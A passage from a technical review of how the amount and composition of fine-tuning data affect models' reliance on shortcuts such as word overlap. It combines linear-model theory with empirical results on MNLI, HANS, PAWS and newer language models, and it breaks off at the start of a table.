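The amount of fine-tuning data determines how far the model moves away from its pretrained prior, and the composition of the data determines the direction. Both of the opposite expectations about MNLI can therefore hold in the same model. Test scores can change abruptly even though the weights change smoothly. With the strong shortcut, accuracy on a challenge set drops from 100% to 0% at the crossover, while in-distribution accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

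The strong shortcut outweighs the core feature only because the core feature doesn't match every label. If it did, a model that started at (1, 0) would stay there for any $n$, even if the shortcut were right 95% of the time. So, at least in a linear model, more data can replace a good prior with a shortcut only if the labels are noisy or the model can't detect the core feature reliably.

The same formula helps answer whether the number or the rate of counterexamples matters. Suppose the core feature matches every label, the shortcut fails in a fraction $p$ of examples, and the model starts at (0, 1). Then $b_c = 1$ and $b_s = \rho = 1 - 2p$, and the weights cross when the number of counterexamples, $pn$, reaches $\lambda/2$. The model then switches to the core feature, whether counterexamples make up 1% of the data or 20%. This is consistent with the feature strength experiments, where the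 core feature also predicted every label. With the correlations from the strong-shortcut dataset, however, a model that starts at (0, 1) never switches, however large the sample. The rate of counterexamples matters there because, for every example in which only the core feature is right, there are nearly five in which only the shortcut is right.

Developers rarely add this exact penalty. But training for a limited number of small steps has a similar effect, because it leaves the weights near their starting point, and taking more steps is roughly like reducing $\lambda$. More examples and more passes over the same examples both raise $n/\lambda$, so they are equivalent in this regression. In practice they differ, if only because a sample of 20 examples may have misleading correlations, and more passes over it won't correct them.

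If there is no penalty and training continues until the error stops falling, the pretrained prior affects the final weights only where the data don't determine them. With identical features, gradient descent still ends at (0.75, 0.25), the point nearest to (0.5, 0) that fits the data. A large model has far more weights than it needs to fit a small dataset, so the data may leave many directions undetermined.

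### Shortcuts that are missing from the data

A direction is also undetermined if the shortcut never appears in the fine-tuning data. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, state this as a lemma, which they attribute to Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Let every fine-tuning input be $x = (x_c, 0)$, and let the pretrained model have a shortcut weight $w_s$ that is not zero. The gradient of the squared error with respect to that weight is

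$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)\,x_{i,s} = 0,$$

because $x_{i,s} = 0$ in every example. The shortcut weight never changes, regardless of how many examples there are or how many times the model sees them. Mathematically, the data are orthogonal to the shortcut. The same is true of the identical features, where the data are orthogonal to the difference between the two weights. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, would eventually remove the shortcut, but it would also remove any useful feature that the data happened not to exercise.

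This matters for how people clean datasets. Xue and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that associates flames with cigarette lighters, because flames appear only in pictures of lighters. Removing every picture with a flame from the fine-tuning data wouldn't make the classifier stop using flames. They propose blending pictures of lighters with flames into pictures of every other class, so that a flame no longer indicates any particular class. This makes the dataset's composition more like that of the inherited-shortcut example. They tried the method on a BERT model that classified comments as toxic or not, using data with no non-toxic comments about one demographic group. Accuracy on the worst group was 62.8%, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative.

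Xue and colleagues also show why fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset alone can't always make up for poor composition. They analyze a linear regression in which two coordinates carry the core feature and the shortcut, and all the others are noise. Their simulations use 8,000 coordinates, a biased dataset of 120,000 examples and a balanced one of only 128. They blend each biased example with a balanced one, giving the balanced example a weight of $s$. With $s = 0$, the regression learns the shortcut. With $s = 1$, it uses only the 128 balanced examples and fits a lot of noise. The error on examples where the shortcut misleads is lowest at an intermediate $s$, and the best $s$ is higher when the bias is stronger. A large dataset therefore helps average out noise even when its composition is poor, a benefit that the two-feature regression leaves out.

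Roh and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can combine shortcuts from both stages of training. In their numerical example, the correct weights on five features are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), and a pretrained model has weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so it relies on the first feature, which is a shortcut. The first two features are zero throughout the fine-tuning data, and the fifth is a new shortcut. Fine-tuning produces (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), while training from scratch on the same data produces (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). By the lemma, fine-tuning leaves the first two weights unchanged, which preserves the correct second weight but also the original shortcut. The fine-tuned model therefore uses both shortcuts, and its average error on four test points is 2, compared with 1 for both the pretrained model and the model trained from scratch.

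That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the two shortcuts have the same value in every test point. If they varied independently, the mean absolute error would be 1 for all three models. But Roh and colleagues did see the same pattern in practice when they fine-tuned T5 to predict film and product ratings. Across 20 distribution shifts, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch. This doesn't establish that shortcuts from both stages were the cause.

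### When pretraining decides which features are easy to use

In the two-feature regression, pretraining supplies the starting weights. Pretraining can also determine how easily each weight changes, which is closer to what Lovering and colleagues meant by extractability. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies this in diagonal linear networks, where each input coordinate $d$ has a hidden weight $w_d$ followed by an output weight $v_d$. Apart from a technicality about signs, the coefficient on coordinate $d$ is $\beta_d = v_d w_d$.

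The network computes a linear function, but it learns differently from an ordinary linear regression. For each coordinate $d$, the gradient of the output weight $v_d$ is proportional to the hidden weight $w_d$, and vice versa. So $v_d$ changes faster when $w_d$ is large, and pretraining enlarges $w_d$ for the coordinates it uses. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the output weights so that the network predicts zero for every input. Only the size of the hidden weights carries over from pretraining, and it determines how quickly each coordinate can come back into use.

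The researchers then train the network until it fits every fine-tuning example. With fewer examples than coordinates, many sets of coefficients do so. They prove that training picks the set with the lowest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_k(z) = \frac{z}{2}\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}} - \frac{\sqrt{k + 4z^2} - \sqrt{k}}{4}.$$

Nobody adds this penalty to the training objective. It is a consequence of gradient descent starting from these particular weights. If the output weights start fine-tuning at zero, then

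$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c\,(1 + \delta)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_d^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\right).$$

Here $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained coefficient, and $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. $\delta$, which lies between −1 and 1, compares the initial scales of the two layers and is positive if the hidden weights are larger. A larger pretrained coefficient gives a larger $k_d$ and a smaller penalty. In the researchers' default setting, $c$ is 0.001, $\delta$ is 0 and pretraining uses a tenth of the coordinates. The penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is then about 0.08 on a coordinate that pretraining used and about 3 on one that it didn't.

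The penalty's shape also affects how many coordinates the network uses. When $z$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty grows with $z^2$, which favors spreading the prediction over many coordinates. This corresponds to lazy learning, in which the hidden weights barely change and the network behaves like a regression on fixed features. When $z$ is large compared with $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to $|z|$, which favors solutions that use only a few coordinates. This corresponds to rich learning, in which training reshapes the hidden weights to suit the task. Depending on the initial scales, the network can be in any of four regimes.

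| Regime | Penalty | Effect on pretrained features | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | Learns a few features afresh | Uses different features from pretraining |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2/\lvert\beta_d^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Reuses them with little change | Uses all the pretrained features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\sum_d \beta_d^2$ | Gets no benefit from them | None of the tasks tested |
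| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Reuses and refines them | Uses a small subset of them |

A network's bias toward few coordinates and its bias toward pretrained ones can't both be as strong as possible. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime is a compromise between the two.

Anguita and colleagues measure the amount of data by the data scale, $\alpha = n/D$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the number of coordinates, so whether a thousand examples is a lot depends on how many coordinates the model has. Because the labels have no noise, one example per coordinate is enough to determine the right coefficients, and pretraining no longer affects the result. At lower data scales, the error depends on how well the penalty suits the task. The researchers calculated error curves with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and compared them with networks trained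 on 50 to 2,500 examples with 5,000 coordinates.

Whether fine-tuning used the same coordinates as pretraining strongly affected the curves when the initial scale was small, but mattered much less when it was large. Making $\delta$ more negative, so that the hidden weights started out relatively small, reduced the error if the fine-tuning task used a small subset of the pretrained coordinates but increased it if the task used all of them. If the network had too little data to learn the pretraining task well, a negative $\delta$ could help even when the two tasks used the same coordinates, because the network could then correct what it had learned.

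In the theory, each input coordinate varies independently of the others and the labels always come from the true coefficients, so more data moves the network toward them. Nothing in this setup is quite like the strong shortcut. The curves show how long the influence of pretraining lasts, but not how more data could lead a model away from a good prior.

Anguita and colleagues tested whether the initial scales matter in nonlinear networks. They pretrained a ResNet-18 image model on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, then fine-tuned it on different numbers of images from the other two. Reducing the initial scale of the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Increasing the scale of the whole network reduced accuracy. Scaling down the output layer before fine-tuning helped mainly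 at intermediate numbers of examples. The advantage over training from scratch also appeared at intermediate numbers of examples when they instead fine-tuned on pictures of house numbers, which were less like the pretraining data.

They also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on modular arithmetic. Smaller initial weights in the first layer generally lowered the error after fine-tuning, and new moduli were noticeably harder to learn when they shared no prime factors with those used in pretraining. These results support the predictions about initial scales, but they are weaker evidence for the account of reusing and refining features, because the experiments didn't directly control how many features the two tasks shared.

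### How fine-tuning can damage good features

The lemma about missing shortcuts concerns weights that stay the same when they should change. A related problem arises if fine-tuning changes some parts of a useful feature but not others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a model that computes $v^\top B x$, where $B$ turns the input into pretrained features and $v$ is the output layer. Since the new task needs its own output layer, $v$ usually starts at random values or zero.

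Two common ways to train such a model are full fine-tuning, which updates $v$ and $B$ together, and linear probing, which freezes $B$ and trains only $v$. In linear probing, the probe itself is the final classifier.

In full fine-tuning, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - v^\top B x_i)\,v\,x_i^\top.$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input. Each term contains $x_i^\top u = 0$, so $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only within the span of the training data, the set of directions formed by combining training inputs. But the output layer applies to every input, including those outside the span.

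A small example shows the damage. Suppose the right output is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has already found that feature, so $B = (1, 1)$. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing finds $v = 1$, which gives the right output for every possible input.

Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ increases both $v$ and the first entry of $B$ until their product is 1, while the second entry stays at 1. With very small steps, $v^2 - B_1^2$ stays constant, so training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $B_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. If the output layer had started at $v = 2$, the result would have been $x_1 + 1.82x_2$. Adding a million more examples with $x_2 = 0$ would not change the result, but one example with a nonzero $x_2$ would be enough to correct the error.

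Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pretrained features are perfect, the out-of-distribution error at every time $t$ during full fine-tuning satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\;\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\;\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1 + \lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}.$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the output layer starts from the correct one, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star$ contains the true weights on the inputs. The angle $\theta$ compares the pretrained features with the directions missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the test inputs' second-moment matrix. The bound applies throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem, but starting with a better output layer can, because it makes $\varphi$ smaller.

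Their remedy is to train only the output layer first (linear probing) and then fine-tune the whole model. They prove that this avoids the damage if the pretrained features are perfect, but that case is nearly trivial because a correct output layer leaves no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. For imperfect features, they support the remedy with experiments.

The researchers tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts using image models that already had good features. In one shift, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracies.

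| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Its average lead across all ten was about seven points, but would be five without the sketches, where the two methods were 24 points apart. Probing averaged 67.1% and full fine-tuning 61.3% even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training.

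Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million. But it can matter in-distribution. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which probing could outperform full fine-tuning with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

The result reverses when its assumptions fail. With features from an older and weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning beat probing by 71% to 66% on one of the shifts. It also did better, 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set that researchers collected to resemble the training data closely. Damage to pretrained features is therefore a risk mainly when those features are good and the test data differ considerably from the fine-tuning data.

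### What linear models leave out

In a linear model, each feature has its own weight, or at least its own direction, so training on data about one feature can leave another unchanged. Features in a deep network share weights. On one of their image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. The features moved more for in-distribution images, as predicted, but the linear theory predicts no movement at all outside the span of the training data. Fine-tuning a deep network on data without a shortcut might therefore still weaken or strengthen that shortcut. The evidence for probing first is stronger, because it reduced both distances by more than 90%.

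Unlike a weighted sum, a nonlinear network can also require both features to be present, or follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Once the network has memorized a counterexample, that example does little more to change the rule, so the result that $\lambda/2$ counterexamples are enough may not hold. A diagonal network also can't build a new feature by combining its inputs. It learns a feature only by finding a coefficient for a coordinate that was there from the start.

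The loss function matters too. Squared error penalizes an output for being too large even if its sign is right, whereas under cross-entropy, which most classifiers use, examples that a model already gets right with high confidence have very little effect. A model that follows a shortcut would then learn mainly from examples where the shortcut fails. This favors the view that more data should correct a crude prior, as long as the model doesn't just memorize those examples.

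Finally, the regression gives each crossover as a multiple of $\lambda$. Nobody sets $\lambda$ in ordinary fine-tuning, and its effective value depends on the network, the learning rate and the number of steps. The theory can therefore suggest that a crossover exists, but not whether it comes after a hundred examples or a hundred thousand, so researchers have had to locate crossovers in image models by experiment.

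## Does adding examples push language models towards shortcuts?

The most direct search for a crossover in language models is by Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They took a model that could attempt a task without labeled examples, fine-tuned it on samples of increasing size, and tested each version on a challenge set. Unless stated otherwise, "amount" here means the number of distinct examples.

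Utama and colleagues used prompt-based fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large. They wrote each premise as a question ("The managers near the scientist resigned?"), followed by a blank and then the hypothesis ("the scientist resigned"), and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) and "no" (contradiction) in the blank. RoBERTa learns to fill in blanks during pretraining, so it can answer without any fine-tuning (zero-shot). Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer with random weights, so the model's answers are random until training starts.

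They fine-tuned on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, which for MNLI means 48 to 1,536 pairs, and drew five random samples of each size. They did the same with two other datasets, SNLI and QQP. SNLI is the predecessor of MNLI. Its challenge set, the Scramble Test, has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model decides whether they are duplicates. Its challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped.

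| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| 512 per label, with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 512 per label, 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| 512 per label, new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

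The scores for fine-tuned models are medians over the five samples. The QQP and PAWS scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so 50 doesn't correspond to guessing. On all three tasks, fine-tuning raised the in-distribution score by more than 30 points and lowered the challenge score. Some changes within HANS were larger than the change in its average. On the general overlap cases, such as those with swapped subjects and objects, median accuracy reached 100% where the answer was entailment and fell below 10% where it wasn't.

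The result doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the prompt or on the model. With three other templates, HANS accuracy fell from about 62% to between 52.7% and 56.0%. With RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT, it fell from between 55% and 59% to about 50%.

### Examples, steps and distance

Because the number of passes was fixed, larger samples also meant more update steps. To separate the two, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per label (96 pairs) for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per label (1,536 pairs) for one to nine. In both cases, accuracy on the HANS counterexamples dropped early and then leveled off. With eight examples per step, one pass over the larger sample takes 192 steps, as many as 16 passes over the smaller one. After the same number of steps, the model trained on the smaller sample still scored higher on HANS. Utama and colleagues conclude that the number of examples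 matters more than the number of steps.

That seems right, but equal numbers of steps don't necessarily change the weights by the same amount. Once a model fits its 96 pairs, the gradients become small, so further steps change the weights little. New examples may therefore matter partly because they keep the weights changing.

Another of their experiments bears on this, because it limits the movement directly. They minimized

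$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight of the model and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value. This is the penalty from the two-feature regression, except that $\alpha$ rises during training, so that the penalty gradually gives way to the task. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects each weight according to its importance for an earlier task. Estimating that importance would require samples of the pretraining data, so the version here treats all weights alike.

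With 512 examples per label, the penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It recovered about a third of the loss on PAWS and on the Scramble Test. Freezing the lowest 18 layers worked less well, since it lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points and made the Scramble score worse. So even with the same number of examples, a model that stays closer to its pretrained weights relies less on overlap. The penalty helped most with mid-sized samples, around 32 examples per label. This is roughly what we would expect from the regression, since a fixed penalty has less effect as the data grow.

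### Did the zero-shot model use sentence structure?

Utama and colleagues say that fine-tuning destroys useful knowledge from pretraining. But the zero-shot model may have had little such knowledge to lose. It may have done well on the counterexamples only because it output "yes" less often.

Their scoring makes this a real concern. They added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" to get the probability of non-entailment. A model that always gave "yes", "maybe" and "no" equal probability would therefore predict non-entailment every time and get every counterexample right. McCoy and colleagues found that this scoring made little difference for fully trained models, because those almost always gave one label more than half the probability. A zero-shot model's probabilities are presumably more evenly spread.

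The average over HANS is a better guide, because entailment is the right answer for exactly half of the pairs. Let $h$ be the share of entailment pairs for which a model answers "entailment", and $f$ the share of non-entailment pairs for which it gives the same answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2} = 50\% + \frac{h - f}{2}.$$

A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of pair has $h = f$ and scores 50%, however often it outputs "yes". RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% zero-shot, so $h$ exceeded $f$ by about 25 points, which a bias against "yes" can't explain by itself. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, the gap was about 10 points.

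It's less clear what the model was using. Its zero-shot score was highest on the general overlap cases, many of which depend on who did what to whom, which suggests that it used some sentence structure. The Scramble Test is weaker evidence, because the two sentences in the entailment example that Utama and colleagues give are identical, and a model could detect that without processing the meaning of either.

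*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) repeated the experiment on BERT and reported accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS. The zero-shot model was only slightly above chance, with 57.5% accuracy on entailment pairs and 53.1% on non-entailment pairs. With 32 examples per label, accuracy was 98.3% on entailment pairs and 3.3% on non-entailment pairs.

In signal detection theory, $d' = z(h) - z(f)$ measures the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, separately from the readiness to say "yes". Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Rajaee and colleagues' averages give a $d'$ of 0.27 for zero-shot BERT and 0.28 after fine-tuning on 32 examples per label. These values are rough, since the fine-tuned figures are averages over a few runs and so close to 100% that small errors matter. Still, BERT seems to have been about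 equally bad at telling the pairs apart before and after fine-tuning, but afterwards it answered "entailment" by default when the words overlapped. Its MNLI accuracy also rose, so it wasn't answering "entailment" to everything.

There is strong evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning makes models rely on word overlap. The evidence that it destroys an ability to use sentence structure is moderate for RoBERTa-large and weak for BERT.

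### How good a test is HANS?

HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on overlap. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI. The model scored 56.2% on the non-entailment half of HANS, but 93.6% on MNLI's own non-entailment pairs with more than 80% overlap. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model may fail on these because it hasn't learned the construction.

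But a pair with more than 80% overlap can still contain a new word, which makes a large difference. Rajaee and colleagues sorted natural SNLI pairs by overlap and tested models fine-tuned on MNLI. On non-entailment pairs with 80% to just under 100% overlap, BERT scored 83.0% and RoBERTa-base 92.7%. With full overlap, they scored 13.3% and 17.6%. Unusual constructions can't be the whole explanation, since the models also fail on ordinary sentences once every word matches. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that some of those SNLI labels are probably wrong, but a drop this large would require a great many wrong labels.

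The sharp drop suggests a slightly different shortcut from "more overlap means entailment". A model could look for a word in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't support, and answer "entailment" if it finds none. This is sensible on most pairs. If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", then "The actor paid the doctor" follows from it and "The actor paid the guard" doesn't. Joshi and colleagues call overlap a necessary feature, one that even an ideal model has to use. HANS tests whether models mistakenly treat it as sufficient.

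HANS only contains pairs with high word overlap, though. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT scored 96.7% on non-entailment pairs but only 55.5% on entailment pairs when the premise contained some, but less than 20%, of the hypothesis's words. It too often predicted non-entailment when the two sentences had few words in common. The sweeps with HANS therefore can't show whether more examples strengthen or weaken this tendency.

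Replacing HANS with an ordinary out-of-distribution dataset wouldn't help much. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) found that methods for reducing question-answering models' reliance on a shortcut sometimes lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, while greater reliance sometimes raised it considerably. The datasets shared many of the same shortcuts, a problem that challenge sets avoid.

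### Counterexamples in small and large samples

A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs contains about one full-overlap counterexample. The table shows the expected numbers of these counterexamples, calculated from McCoy and colleagues' counts, next to Rajaee and colleagues' HANS results for BERT.

| MNLI pairs | Full overlap, entailment | Full overlap, non-entailment | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
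|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 48 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 96 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 1,536 | 8 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| All of MNLI | 2,158 | 261 | 98.5% | 29.3% |

The last row comes from standard fine-tuning with a new output layer, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, accuracy on the counterexamples seems to fall sharply over the first hundred or so pairs, then partly recover somewhere between 1,536 and 392,702 pairs.

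RoBERTa-large recovers further. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it on all of MNLI and got 77.1% on HANS. This is well above the 52.6% that Utama and colleagues got by fine-tuning on 1,536 pairs with the same kind of output layer, and above the zero-shot 62.6%. Some of the gain may come from longer training, which Tu and colleagues found also helps.

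The two opposing expectations about MNLI therefore both look partly right, but at different sample sizes. The number of counterexamples grows with the sample, from about one to several hundred.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples were responsible. They ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, but it did not change when they removed the same number of random pairs. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

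The 6.4% appears to refer to the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs rather than a few hundred counterexamples. Most of those must have had only partial overlap, since Tu and colleagues count just 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap. McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably because the two groups match words differently.

In a cleaner experiment on QQP, they trained BERT on several datasets at once and removed 228 non-duplicate pairs with full overlap from QQP's 364,000 pairs. Accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs instead. QQP accuracy stayed at 91.3%. So a few hundred examples can matter, although PAWS accuracy was below 50% even with them.

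The kind of counterexample matters too. About 85% of the 727 MNLI pairs are general overlap cases, in which the hypothesis isn't simply an unbroken stretch or a clause of the premise. BERT's HANS accuracy was 75.8% on these cases, 59.1% on clauses and 52.7% on unbroken stretches. Some patterns also take many more examples to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on challenge examples, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account that harder-to-extract features need more evidence.

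Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then trained it further on 66,000 pairs that were hard for a simpler model to learn. This raised accuracy on the HANS counterexamples from 29.3% to 55.9%. When they left the 782 full-overlap counterexamples out of the extra training, accuracy still reached 50.3%, so most of the gain evidently came from other hard pairs. However, the first round of training had already included those 782 counterexamples, so this doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

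The other experiment used small samples drawn evenly from four levels of overlap for each label, so that overlap no longer predicted the answer. With 512 examples per label, BERT got 15.8% of the HANS counterexamples right, compared with 0.1% when fine-tuned on ordinary samples. With 64 per label it got 35.1%, and with 128 it got 7.7%. The results varied widely between runs, but all were far below the zero-shot 53.1%. BERT leaned towards "entailment" on overlapping pairs even when overlap didn't predict the label in its fine-tuning data.

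Utama and colleagues suggest that larger samples contain more pairs that support the shortcut. This can't fully explain the results for the smallest samples. Around 59% of random samples with 32 examples per label contain no entailment pair with full overlap, yet BERT already answered "entailment" for nearly all of HANS at that sample size. It must have generalized from pairs with partial overlap. A model could learn from such pairs to look for unsupported words, and it would then answer "entailment" whenever all the words match.

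The zero-shot model's answers showed no overlap bias, so Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't come from pretraining. But the model was probably well prepared to adopt the rule, because it did so after 96 examples, most of which provide little evidence for it. Pretraining may have made overlap very easy to extract without yet connecting it to the word "yes".

### Larger and newer models

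Few researchers seem to have run comparable sweeps on large instruction-tuned models. The closest recent work uses base models or a single sample size.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older base model, on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs. They then trained each version on up to 73,080 more pairs, either real ones from MNLI or synthetic ones written by another copy of Llama-2. They expected the synthetic pairs to raise MNLI accuracy and lower HANS accuracy. Both changes clearly occurred only in the model that had started with 20,000 pairs. HANS accuracy also dropped considerably, though not steadily, in the model that had started with all of MNLI. In most settings, HANS accuracy was higher after training on additional real pairs than on synthetic ones.

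The composition of the data had a much clearer effect. Zhang and Pavlick also built a synthetic set in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on the general overlap counterexamples towards zero. The unfiltered synthetic data may have done less harm because, although full overlap was more common there than in MNLI, its correlation with entailment was only slightly stronger.

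Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two newer models on 1,000 MNLI pairs. A sample of that size would contain less than one full-overlap counterexample on average. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, 99.9% on HANS entailment pairs and 39.2% on HANS non-entailment pairs. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1%. These models still rely on overlap, though less than BERT did after a similar amount of data. Without zero-shot scores or results for other sample sizes, we can't tell whether fine-tuning increased this reliance.

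Gao and colleagues also tried using instructions to make up for what the sample lacked. During training, they rewarded the model for giving the right answer when told to use the full meaning of both sentences, and penalized it for giving the right answer when told to rely on overlap. They then tested it without either instruction. Accuracy on the HANS counterexamples rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, with almost no change on MNLI.

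They did vary the number of examples in a different task, classifying comments as toxic, where words for gender groups can serve as a shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 650 comments gave an average F1 score below 0.50 across comments about four gender groups, compared with 0.76 when using the full set of about 19,400. The lower score could reflect reliance on the shortcut, but it could also mean that the model hadn't yet learned to recognize toxic comments, so the improvement is weak evidence about reliance on the shortcut.

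*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to answer questions about videos raised its accuracy without the video by 17.0 points on one benchmark, Perception Test, but did not change its accuracy with the video. The model relied more on guessing from the text after fine-tuning. On another benchmark, SSv2, fine-tuning increased how much seeing the video helped the model. The same fine-tuning can therefore make a model rely less on a useful feature on one test and more on another.

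Work on post-training methods has mostly varied how often the shortcut appears in the data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. On an instruction-following task called "tiny constraints", with the spurious correlation in 90% of the data, average accuracy was 32.9% for supervised fine-tuning, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. Raising the rate from 10% to 90% lowered DPO's accuracy by three points, from 40.1% to 37.1%.

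On another instruction-following task, "not in vs all ends", the rate made little difference because most of the models failed at both rates. At the 10% rate, supervised fine-tuning scored 0% and KTO scored 0.2%. DPO averaged 11.9% at the 10% rate and 13.3% at the 90% rate, but the 11.9% came almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0%, while the two larger models scored about 1% or less.

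## Does longer training on the same data have the same effect?

Here, "amount" means the number of passes over a fixed dataset. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, extra passes over the same 96 MNLI pairs lowered accuracy on the HANS counterexamples at first and then changed it little. A sample that small almost never contains a full-overlap counterexample, and repeating it doesn't add one. The full MNLI dataset does contain some, and longer training on it mostly makes models rely less on overlap. By contrast, image models often lose an advantage on out-of-distribution data as fine-tuning continues.

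### Longer training on MNLI

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned models on all of MNLI and tested them on the general overlap part of HANS after one pass through the data and after six. The table gives medians over six runs, and its last column is the mean of the two HANS columns.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | HANS mean |
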